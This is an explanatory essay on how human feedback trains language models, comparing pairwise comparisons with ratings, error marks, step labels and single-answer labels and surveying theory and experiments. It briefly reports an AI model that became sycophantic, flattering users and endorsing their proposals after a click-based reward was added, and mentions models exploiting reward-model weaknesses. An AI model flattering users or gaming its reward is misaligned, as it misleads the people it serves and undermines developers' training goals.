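# Pairwise comparisons and richer human feedback in training aligned language models

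## What does a pairwise comparison teach a model, and why did it become the standard?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further on human feedback. The most common kind is the pairwise comparison, a label that records which of two outputs for the same prompt a judge prefers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels to train the model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF "currently the dominant technique" for shaping a model's behavior after pre-training.

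A pairwise comparison shows which of two answers someone preferred, but not why they preferred it or what a better answer would have looked like. Annotators, the people developers pay to judge or write outputs, could provide much more information by marking the faulty sentence, rewriting the answer or explaining what is wrong with it. This takes longer, and researchers disagree about whether it is worth the time.

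### From choices to scores

RLHF usually starts from a model that already imitates demonstrations, which are good answers written by people. Annotators compare outputs from this model. Developers then train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, to agree with the annotators' choices. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those of the starting model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without this penalty, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

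The second step needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, rA and rB:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, A should win 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. A label in favor of A widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 0.27, the predicted chance that A would lose. A label in favor of B is less expected, so it narrows the gap by more, in proportion to 0.73. These adjustments cancel out when 73% of the labels favor A.

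This is how ordinal labels, which give only an order, produce cardinal scores, which also measure how much better one answer is. The gap between two scores depends on how annotators split, so a 73–27 split implies a gap of 1 and an 88–12 split a gap of 2. The zero point stays unknown no matter how many labels are collected, because scores of 101.5 and 100.5 predict exactly the same choices as 1.5 and 0.5. Liu and colleagues note that only differences are identifiable from pairs. Comparing two excellent answers can therefore produce the same data as comparing two dreadful ones.

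### How much one label carries

A label with two possible values can carry at most one bit, the amount of information that settles a fair coin toss. Annotator mistakes reduce that amount. If both answers are equally likely to be better and the annotator picks correctly with probability p, the label carries 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). At p = 0.73, H is about 0.84, which leaves 0.16 bits per label, so it takes about six labels to make up one bit.

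The amount of information in a comparison depends heavily on the pair. An annotator who is right 90% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits per comparison, and one who is right 55% of the time supplies less than 0.01 bits. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its openly released chat models, shows a similar pattern in real data. Annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the winner. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched 80.7% of their choices when they had called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in all, which could hold at most about 177 kilobytes of information if only the winners were recorded.

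That is very little data for steering a model with billions of parameters, so why did the field settle on it?

### How comparisons became the standard

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognize good behavior but cannot demonstrate it, such as controlling a simulated body with many joints and a very non-human shape. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 900 labels, which took less than an hour of one person's time, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behavior for which nobody had a formula.

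"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of scores mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. A side experiment replaced the human with a program that supplied the exact total reward of each clip, and fitted the reward model to those numbers. Even against these exact scores, learning from comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in scale that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

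Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using about 65,000 comparisons. They argued that training on demonstrations penalizes serious mistakes, such as inventing a fact, no more than minor ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. It also teaches the model to reproduce the bad examples in the data. Judges preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to the human-written originals 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on demonstrations. Part of the advantage came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, but after a correction for length judges still preferred the summaries of the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model about 65% of the time.

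Two years later, OpenAI applied the recipe to general instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. To save time, they had each annotator rank between four and nine answers at once. Nine answers yield 36 pairs, but much of their information is redundant (a full ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits), and the reward model overfitted until the team processed all the pairs from each prompt together. Annotators preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

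Ouyang and colleagues also report that their annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The annotators' accuracy could be higher, because two people who err independently agree less often than either is right. If every pair had one correct answer, this rate would imply about 84% accuracy, or 0.36 bits of information per label.

The models in these papers are long obsolete, but the recipe has changed less than one might expect. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main simplification, a method called DPO that drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning but keeps the pairs, the Bradley-Terry model and the same underlying objective.

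The fullest public account of practice in 2026 comes from the researcher Nathan Lambert. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, he says that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings. Annotators often grade how strongly they prefer an answer, and developers then reduce the grade to "chosen" and "rejected". Ratings of single answers mostly survive as metadata, and finer-grained and written feedback gets little use. *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, describes a small contract as costing roughly $500,000 over six weeks, with much of the early data wasted. The data also become outdated, because developers want comparisons between outputs of the model they are currently training. In mathematics and other checkable domains, they can build pairs automatically from a correct answer and an incorrect one. How far AI feedback has replaced human judges at the leading laboratories is unknown,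 since they do not publish the mix.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Comparisons, demonstrations and edits seem so different that it is hard to argue about which is best. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats anything a person does to guide a machine as a choice from a set of options, some of them only implied. A grounding function maps each option to behavior by the machine. The person then picks an option c with probability proportional to exp(β × reward of the behavior that c maps to), where β measures how reliably the person picks well. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

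| Feedback | Options the person chose from | Behavior each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviors shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every behavior the person could have shown | Itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Improved version | The original and the improved version | Itself |
| Reward or punishment | "Good" or "bad" | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

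Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences between comparisons, demonstrations and corrections with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. A person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug. The robot can now rule out every reward function that rewards walking on the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal because both paths end there. A demonstration of the same path rules out more, since the alternatives include paths that never reach the goal and paths that graze the rug and dirty it. A correction is more informative than the comparison and nearly as informative as the demonstration, but every corrected path still ends at the goal, so the robot again learns nothing about the goal.

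For text, a correction (an edited version of the model's own output) fits most naturally in the "improved version" row. It adds another comparison, in which the edited answer beats the original, but the model did not have to produce the better answer itself.

This framework gives defenders of simple feedback a better argument than its low cost. If a demonstration amounts to choosing one behavior over every alternative at once, then enough comparisons of the right pairs could convey everything it does about the reward. Richer forms of feedback also depend on assumptions about the alternatives. To learn from a demonstration, the machine has to assume what else the person could have done, and a wrong assumption can make its estimate of the reward worse, whereas a comparison shows both options. A judgment can also take only a few seconds, people judge better than they write, and comparisons worked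 better than exact scores on Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks. Pre-training has already supplied the knowledge and grammar, so on this view the labels need only select among things the model can already do, and 177 kilobytes might be enough.

Learning from comparisons depends on having the right pairs. If a model never produces a good answer, there is never one to compare, but a demonstration can show it one directly. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated learner choose which feedback to request, demonstrations were the best choice early on and comparisons were best later, for fine adjustment, which is the order RLHF already uses.

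### A thousand demonstrations, or a million comparisons

If selection is all that tuning does, it may not need comparisons. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made that case in *LIMA*. They hypothesized that a model learns almost everything in pre-training and that later tuning only teaches it which style to answer in. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, 750 of them from web forums and similar sites, and used no preference data. On 300 test prompts, judges found its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. In a separate test on a smaller model, using 16 times as many forum examples brought no improvement.

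The result is impressive for 1,000 examples, but it is weak evidence against comparisons. GPT-4's answer was strictly better in the other 57% of cases. The rivals also started from different pre-trained models, so the study doesn't isolate what comparisons add. Ouyang and colleagues had come closer to isolating it by testing InstructGPT against a model of the same size and origin trained only on demonstrations. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also concede that such examples take great effort to write and that their model was less robust than commercial products.

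The idea that tuning teaches only style has not held up well either. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned a newer model, Llama 3 8B, on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The model did far better on grade-school mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions when trained on the task examples, so tuning had taught it something about the task as well as style.

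Meta's Llama 2 team agreed with LIMA that a small, clean set of demonstrations beats millions of mediocre ones, but disagreed about what should come next. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, when the model's answers were often competitive with the annotators' own, and shifted their effort to comparisons. *Llama 2* gives two reasons. A model that imitates people also imitates their worst work, whereas comparisons quickly make bad answers less likely. Imitation also limits the model to the level of the best annotators, whereas people can pick the better of two answers even when they could not have written either.

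The second reason matters more as models improve, though the report offers it as an interpretation and does not test it separately. Comparisons can train a model to write better answers than annotators can write themselves, but only while annotators can still tell which answer is better.

### Do the labels need to come in pairs?

A still simpler form of feedback labels a single answer good or bad, as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button does. Such labels are abundant because ordinary users produce them for free. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that they can replace pairs. The paper starts from a surprising result with a standard reinforcement learning objective that used no reward model and simply gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. This matched DPO on every model tested except the largest, which suggested that the form of the objective mattered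 more than the detail in the data.

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The method measures how much more probable training has made an answer and subtracts the average shift across the model's outputs, which serves as the reference point. It then passes the difference through an S-shaped curve that flattens at the extremes, so further changes there count for less. Training aims to move good answers above the reference point and bad ones below it. Jeon and colleagues had likewise treated praise and blame as judgments relative to what the person expected.

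KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. The team split n pairs into 2n separately labeled answers, so KTO trained on the same answers as DPO but without the information about which answer had beaten which. It still matched DPO after the team removed as much as 90% of the good examples. This is solid evidence that feedback does not need to come in pairs. The result has not changed practice much, and Lambert still lists single-answer labels among the options that developers have explored less.

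In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing whatever they proposed. The following month, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

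The episode doesn't undermine KTO's comparison with DPO, because the fault lay in what the clicks measured. It does weaken the argument that abundant feedback is an advantage. More labels average out random mistakes, but if users tend to reward flattery, a million more clicks only make the reward model score flattery highly more consistently. Pairing would probably not have helped, since OpenAI had also run A/B tests, in which some users try the new version while others keep the old one, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

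## What do comparisons leave out, however many are collected?

Collecting more comparisons makes a reward model's scores more precise, but precise scores can still put answers in the wrong order. One reason is that comparisons don't record how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. Another is how people judge answers, and a different format may not help with that.

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide RLHF's problems into tractable ones and "fundamental" ones, which no method that still counts as RLHF could fully solve. They class the tradeoff between the richness and the efficiency of feedback as fundamental, and find drawbacks in every format. Comparisons don't show precisely how strong a preference is. Ratings do, but they take more thought, and annotators use the scale inconsistently.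 Choosing a label from a fixed list is easy, but the choice is misleading if the list lacks the right option. Corrections take effort and skill. Written criticism can convey the most per judgment, but people write imprecisely, which makes it hard to turn their words into a score.

One example of what comparisons miss involves two types of answer. The annotator always sees type A as worth 1. They see type B as worth 10 on 40% of examples, but on the other 60% they overlook its merit and see it as worth 0. B is worth 4 on average, so averaging ratings would put it first, yet it loses 60% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore puts B below A by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training steers the model toward A. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of 0.41 more precise. The labels would also be identical if B were worth 1,000 whenever the annotator noticed its merit.

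### Pooling people who judge differently

A 60–40 split can also come from two groups of annotators who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is not available to the reward model, such as who gave the label or which criterion they applied. Its example is a college admissions chatbot whose developer asks customers whether they like answers about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers come from richer families and mildly prefer other content. The fitted reward model then scores the grant answer about 1.39 below the alternative, even though that answer may determine whether some of the other 20% can afford college.

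Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled labels ranks answers by Borda count. Under this voting rule, a candidate earns one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it, no matter how strongly the voter prefers it. The fit matches this ranking because training settles when the sum of each answer's predicted win rates equals the sum of its win rates in the data. An answer with a higher average win rate against all the others must therefore get a higher score.

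This is often harmless. If hidden context only adds random error of the same kind to every answer's value, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can recover the ranking by average value in every case, even from unlimited comparisons. They add that giving little weight to extreme preferences is sometimes an advantage, since catering to people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

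One remedy, distributional preference learning, keeps the comparisons but has the reward model give each answer a range of possible scores. The model is trained so that a score drawn at random from the preferred answer's range is likely to be higher than one drawn from the other's. A wide range suggests that the answer's score depends on who judges it or which criteria they use. A cautious developer can rank answers by the low end of their ranges.

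They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They did not give the reward models the criterion used for each pair. They then checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Matches annotators on helpfulness |
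|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, ranked by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the caution, since without it the distributional model did worse than the standard one. The test covers only how reward models rank answers to jailbreaks known in 2023, and no chatbot was trained on the new scores. Developers who know which criterion each label reflects can more simply train a separate reward model for each criterion and choose how to combine them.

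Later work put a number on the cost of pooling. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that every user follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own values between 0 and 1, multiplied by a number β that measures how decisively they choose. They compare the average value of the best possible model with that of the trained one. If each user supplies one comparison, every training method has a worst case in which this ratio is at least

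(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

At β = 1, the ratio is 1.08, a small loss. At β = 5, where users pick the best answer over the worst 99% of the time, the ratio is 2.5. Less decisive users reveal more about how strongly they prefer an answer, because the rate at which they choose it rises almost in proportion to the strength of their preference. But some of the loss in practice comes from the training method. Standard RLHF does worse in the worst case than Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the same comparisons to train a model whose answers are chosen at least half the time against those of any rival model.

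### When everyone agrees

Comparisons can fail even without disagreement or mistakes. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, share the view that tuning only selects among things a model can already do. In their version, tuning teaches the model which strategy to use on which prompt. A model faces far more prompts than it can tell apart, so it has to use the same strategy on many of them. Choosing that strategy is like holding an election with prompts as the voters and strategies as the candidates.

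The table below follows one of their examples, with values added for illustration. The model cannot distinguish the three prompts, so it must use one strategy for all of them.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The cautious strategy is best overall, but it doesn't rank first on any prompt. RLHF picks the direct strategy instead. Enough ratings, even noisy ones, would show that the cautious strategy is better.

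Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen to any pre-trained model and any training method that relies only on comparisons. There is always some goal for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, the factor is on the order of 10. This holds even if the comparisons are unlimited, free of error and collected during training. But the theorem describes a worst case. Developers' actual goals may be less unfavorable, and nobody knows how many strategies a real model has.

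Zhao and colleagues use backtracking, in which a model stops partway through a solution and revises it, to argue that the problem matters in practice. They found that most of the backtracking by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was unnecessary. A model cannot easily tell in advance when it will need to backtrack, so frequent backtracking resembles the cautious strategy in the table. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they picked two correct answers, only one of which contained backtracking, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro act as the annotator. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases.

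That preference is reasonable for any single pair, since both answers were correct and one was more direct. It would become harmful in training only if such pairs outweighed those in which backtracking corrected the answer, which the experiment did not test by training a model. In mathematics and programming, developers can also avoid the problem by rewarding correct results automatically. The argument matters more for tasks such as planning a trip or writing a research report, where people have to judge the result.

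### Can noise or a few ratings fill the gap?

The main reply is that the noise in annotators' choices shows how strong their preferences are, and the Bradley-Terry model relies on this. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) proves that when choices follow a known probability model based on rewards, learning from preferences reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with little or no added difficulty.

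This works only if the assumed link between noise and strength is correct. Zhao and colleagues consider another version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer's chance of winning is its share of the pair's total value. An answer worth 0.9 then beats one worth 0.1 in 90% of comparisons, and an answer worth 0.009 beats one worth 0.001 just as often. We can no longer tell from the labels which prompt matters more, and the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

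How often people choose an answer also stops indicating how much better it is when the choice is obvious. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a glaring spelling mistake to the same answer with one. Nearly everyone will also prefer sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both splits are close to 100–0, so a Bradley-Terry fit treats the two improvements as equally important. Real datasets usually contain only one label per pair. A reward model can still estimate frequencies by pooling similar pairs, but this does not help distinguish the two improvements if their frequencies are the same.

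Training forces trade-offs between prompts. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run, the model's loss on 27% of them was higher at the end than at the start. Two developers could agree on every comparison in the dataset and still disagree about which of those trade-offs were worth making.

A more practical reply is to add a little cardinal data, for example by having annotators flag especially bad answers or record how much better one answer is than another. Zhao and colleagues argue that a small amount of this data would remove most of the loss. They rely on a voting method from *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019). The method starts from each voter's ranking and uses a binary search to find which candidates come close to the voter's favorite in value. The number of questions per voter grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates,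 and the loss stays below a fixed limit.

The voters in this analogy are prompts, so the "small amount" of ratings is needed for every prompt. Ignoring constant factors, 100 strategies would require about 44 ratings per prompt, which is few compared with the 4,950 possible pairs but far more than annotators normally provide. A single rating per prompt would not be enough in the worst case, according to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021). The theory supports mixing ratings with comparisons, but experiments are needed to find out how many ratings a typical task requires.

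### Equally good, or hard to tell apart?

All of this assumes that annotators notice what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, asks what happens when they do not. A vote close to 50–50 may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see, such as a subtle factual error in fluent prose. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in quality. Xing instead writes the gap implied by the votes as

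implied gap = default + attention × true difference

The default covers habits such as favoring a familiar format. Attention measures how strongly a true difference affects people's choices, and it can vary from pair to pair. In Xing's example, three answers have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there is no default. The example uses one of the settings for which the result holds.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Implied gap | Votes for the better answer |
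|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

A fitted ranking can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, for an average of 64%. The fit ranks by average win rate, as a Borda count does, so it scores B at about 1.11, A at about 0.98 and C at zero. B ranks first because its advantage over C is easy to see, which raises its average.

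Xing shows that very different combinations of quality, attention and defaults can produce exactly the same votes, so collecting more votes doesn't reveal which combination produced them. Even finding out which of two answers is better takes more labels when attention is low. Halving attention roughly quadruples the number needed, and at zero attention no number is enough.

However, uneven attention can produce detectable inconsistencies in the votes. If a single set of scores explained the votes, the gap between A and C would equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. In the example, the sum is 2.4 but the observed gap is 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. These inconsistencies made up 4.2%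 of the variation in the gaps implied by the votes, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008).

This is modest evidence. The excess is small, and its p-value rises to 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each side. Xing acknowledges that pooling different prompts and voters can also produce such inconsistencies, even when every voter is paying attention. A consistent bias, such as one toward concise answers, would fit a single set of scores perfectly, so this test would not detect it.

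A richer format would help if the annotator saw the difference but the label did not record its size. If the annotator missed the error, a rating would be wrong too, and the annotator could not mark or correct it. More time alone does not solve this. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. Marking errors sentence by sentence might make annotators read more closely, but the improvement would then come from the closer reading, which annotators could also do before making a comparison.

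An easier option is to record how long people take to choose. Xing analyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Xing could infer almost nothing about the size of the difference from their choices, but could infer a little from their response times. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to estimate the strength of preferences, which improved predictions of new choices on simulated data. Shuffling the times removed much of the benefit, so the times themselves were informative. But people have no reason to slow down for a factual error they don't notice. To catch such errors, annotators need better ways to check answers, such as access to sources or help from another model.

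### Are preferences the wrong target?

A philosophical objection is that even a perfect record of what people prefer, and how strongly, might be the wrong thing to train on. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people form preferences from their values and reasons, change them over time, and sometimes cannot rank two options at all. Preferences can also adapt to oppressive or addictive circumstances, and some are unacceptable. Most users may say, if asked, that they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but that does not settle whether the model should do it.

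"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes training AI systems to meet standards that suit their role and that the people affected have negotiated. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant does not assume it knows what the user wants, leaves hard personal choices to the user, and may refuse requests that would harm others.

The best reply draws on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own observation that annotators in RLHF usually don't report their personal wishes. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, had them judge answers by criteria such as helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Such comparisons are already evidence about a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept learned rewards for narrow tasks, such as solving math homework, where people can readily weigh correctness against length.

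On this reading, the objection is mostly about what developers ask and whose answers count. In the copyright case, they could ask which of two outputs better respects authors' rights, or give rights holders a veto, and still collect comparisons. But developers cannot tell from a comparison alone which standard decided it. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, a reward model trained on pooled labels balances them by Borda count, unless developers record the criterion with each label or specify which standard should prevail.

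## Does richer human feedback train better models?

A clean test would give annotators the same outputs and the same amount of time, change only the format of their feedback, and compare the trained models. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz et al., 2025) came close to this in simulation. It generated six types of feedback for a range of control tasks and found that types other than comparisons could also train strong reward models. But simulated annotators don't get tired or misread an answer, so the results are weak evidence of how well feedback from people would work.

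In experiments with human annotators, changes in the feedback format usually come with changes in the cost, the amount of data and the quality of the baseline. Much of the apparent benefit of richer feedback depends on these other factors.

### Ratings

Ratings are the smallest step up from comparisons, and ratings of two answers should imply which one the annotator prefers. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this by having annotators rate answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B, from 1 to 7 and separately compare pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of 500 pairs. When GPT-3.5 was the annotator, they differed for 58% of 42,000 pairs.

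Most of these conflicts were mild. In 45% of the human cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two formats picked opposite winners in only 14.2%. The format may not explain most of the conflicts, since changing the annotator might have altered the results almost as much. If a tie against a winner counts as half an agreement, ratings and comparisons agreed about 63% of the time, and a fourth annotator making comparisons agreed with the combined judgment of three others 62.7% of the time.

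Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. Human judges compared these picks with answers from DaVinci-003. The win rate rose from 33.9% for an unselected answer to 39.2% with the rating-trained model and 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. When the judges rated answers instead, the rating-trained model gained slightly more, 5.0 points against 4.3 for the comparison-trained model. A reward model can therefore do better when the test uses the same kind of feedback it was trained on, and most tests of reward models consist of comparisons.

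Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a better-matched experiment in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). Annotators rated each answer on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness, and then said which of two answers was slightly better, better or much better. After filtering, 6,766 pairs remained for training. The rating-based reward models follow SteerLM, an NVIDIA approach in which the model learns to predict the ratings directly instead of inferring scores from choices. The team tested all the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer.

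| Feedback used to train the reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons, winner only | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Weighting pairs by strength of preference makes a "much better" pair count three times as much as a "slightly better" one. This nearly closed the gap with ratings, which led Wang and colleagues to conclude that the format matters little if training uses all the information in it. The two formats also complement each other. In 45.5% of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them.

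These differences are small, and they may not carry over to the language model itself. When the team trained language models with DPO, those trained with preference strength scored 52.9 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, and those trained without it scored 52.8, with a margin of error of about 3 points. However, RewardBench only tests which of two answers to the same prompt is better, so it cannot detect the trade-offs between prompts that the theoretical case for cardinal data concerned.

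### Marking the errors

A low rating shows that an answer is bad but not where it goes wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark the faulty passages and name the type of fault. They trained one reward model to detect irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent clauses, another to detect false or unverifiable sentences, and a third to score how complete the whole answer was.

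During reinforcement learning, the first two reward models give each segment +1 if it looks sound and −1 if it does not, and this score is multiplied by a weight for that type of fault. The weight for factual errors was 0.5. If the first sentence of an answer is correct and the second is false, the language model receives +0.5 at the end of the first and −0.5 at the end of the second. Ordinary RLHF gives only one score, at the end of the answer.

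Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of this timing in a test on toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier instead of new human marks. One copy of GPT-2 received a single reward at the end of its text. Another received a reward after every sentence, equal to how much that sentence lowered the toxicity score. Apart from a constant, the sentence rewards add up to the single reward, so the two copies differed only in when the reward arrived. The researchers sampled four outputs per prompt and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic one across prompts. This average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards.

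This is good evidence that localized rewards help, although the same classifier was used as both the reward and the test. It is weaker evidence for having people mark errors, because any reward model that can score an unfinished answer, including one trained on comparisons, could supply localized rewards.

The second experiment used human marks. A small model, already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, answered ambiguous factual questions using supplied passages. Annotators marked errors in its answers to about 2,800 more questions, and the same group also compared answers to provide training data for a conventional RLHF baseline. On 200 test questions, judges preferred the model trained on marked errors 30.5% of the time and the baseline 24.5%, and called the rest ties. This difference, 61 questions against 49, could easily be due to chance. The benefit was clearer for specific faults. The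 model trained on marked errors gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%, and it made fewer factual errors.

The baseline was also weak. Its reward model correctly predicted only 57.2% of held-out choices, not much better than chance, whereas the completeness model was correct on 70.9% of pairs. A better comparison-trained model would have been harder to beat. But long answers with several kinds of fault are hard to compare, and annotators agreed more often about the marks than about which answer was better overall.

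Marking one answer took about 6 minutes and cost $1.65 per question, the same as making all six comparisons among four answers. Marking therefore cost about four times as much per answer examined. Writing a demonstration took about 15 minutes.

Separate reward models also let developers adjust how much each quality counts, which a single score does not allow. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, the average answer became about a quarter shorter, and the share of sentences that their factuality model judged free of errors fell from 82% to 76%. When they removed the relevance model, the language model copied long stretches of the source passages.

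### Checking each step

Process supervision applies the same idea to reasoning by judging each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tested it on grade-school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, with less labeling. But correct reasoning required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Their best system reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%.

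On harder competition problems, process supervision improved the final answers too. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. They used reward models to choose among 1,860 candidate solutions per problem. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. Neither study used pairwise comparisons as a baseline, so they show only that step labels can be more useful than outcome labels.

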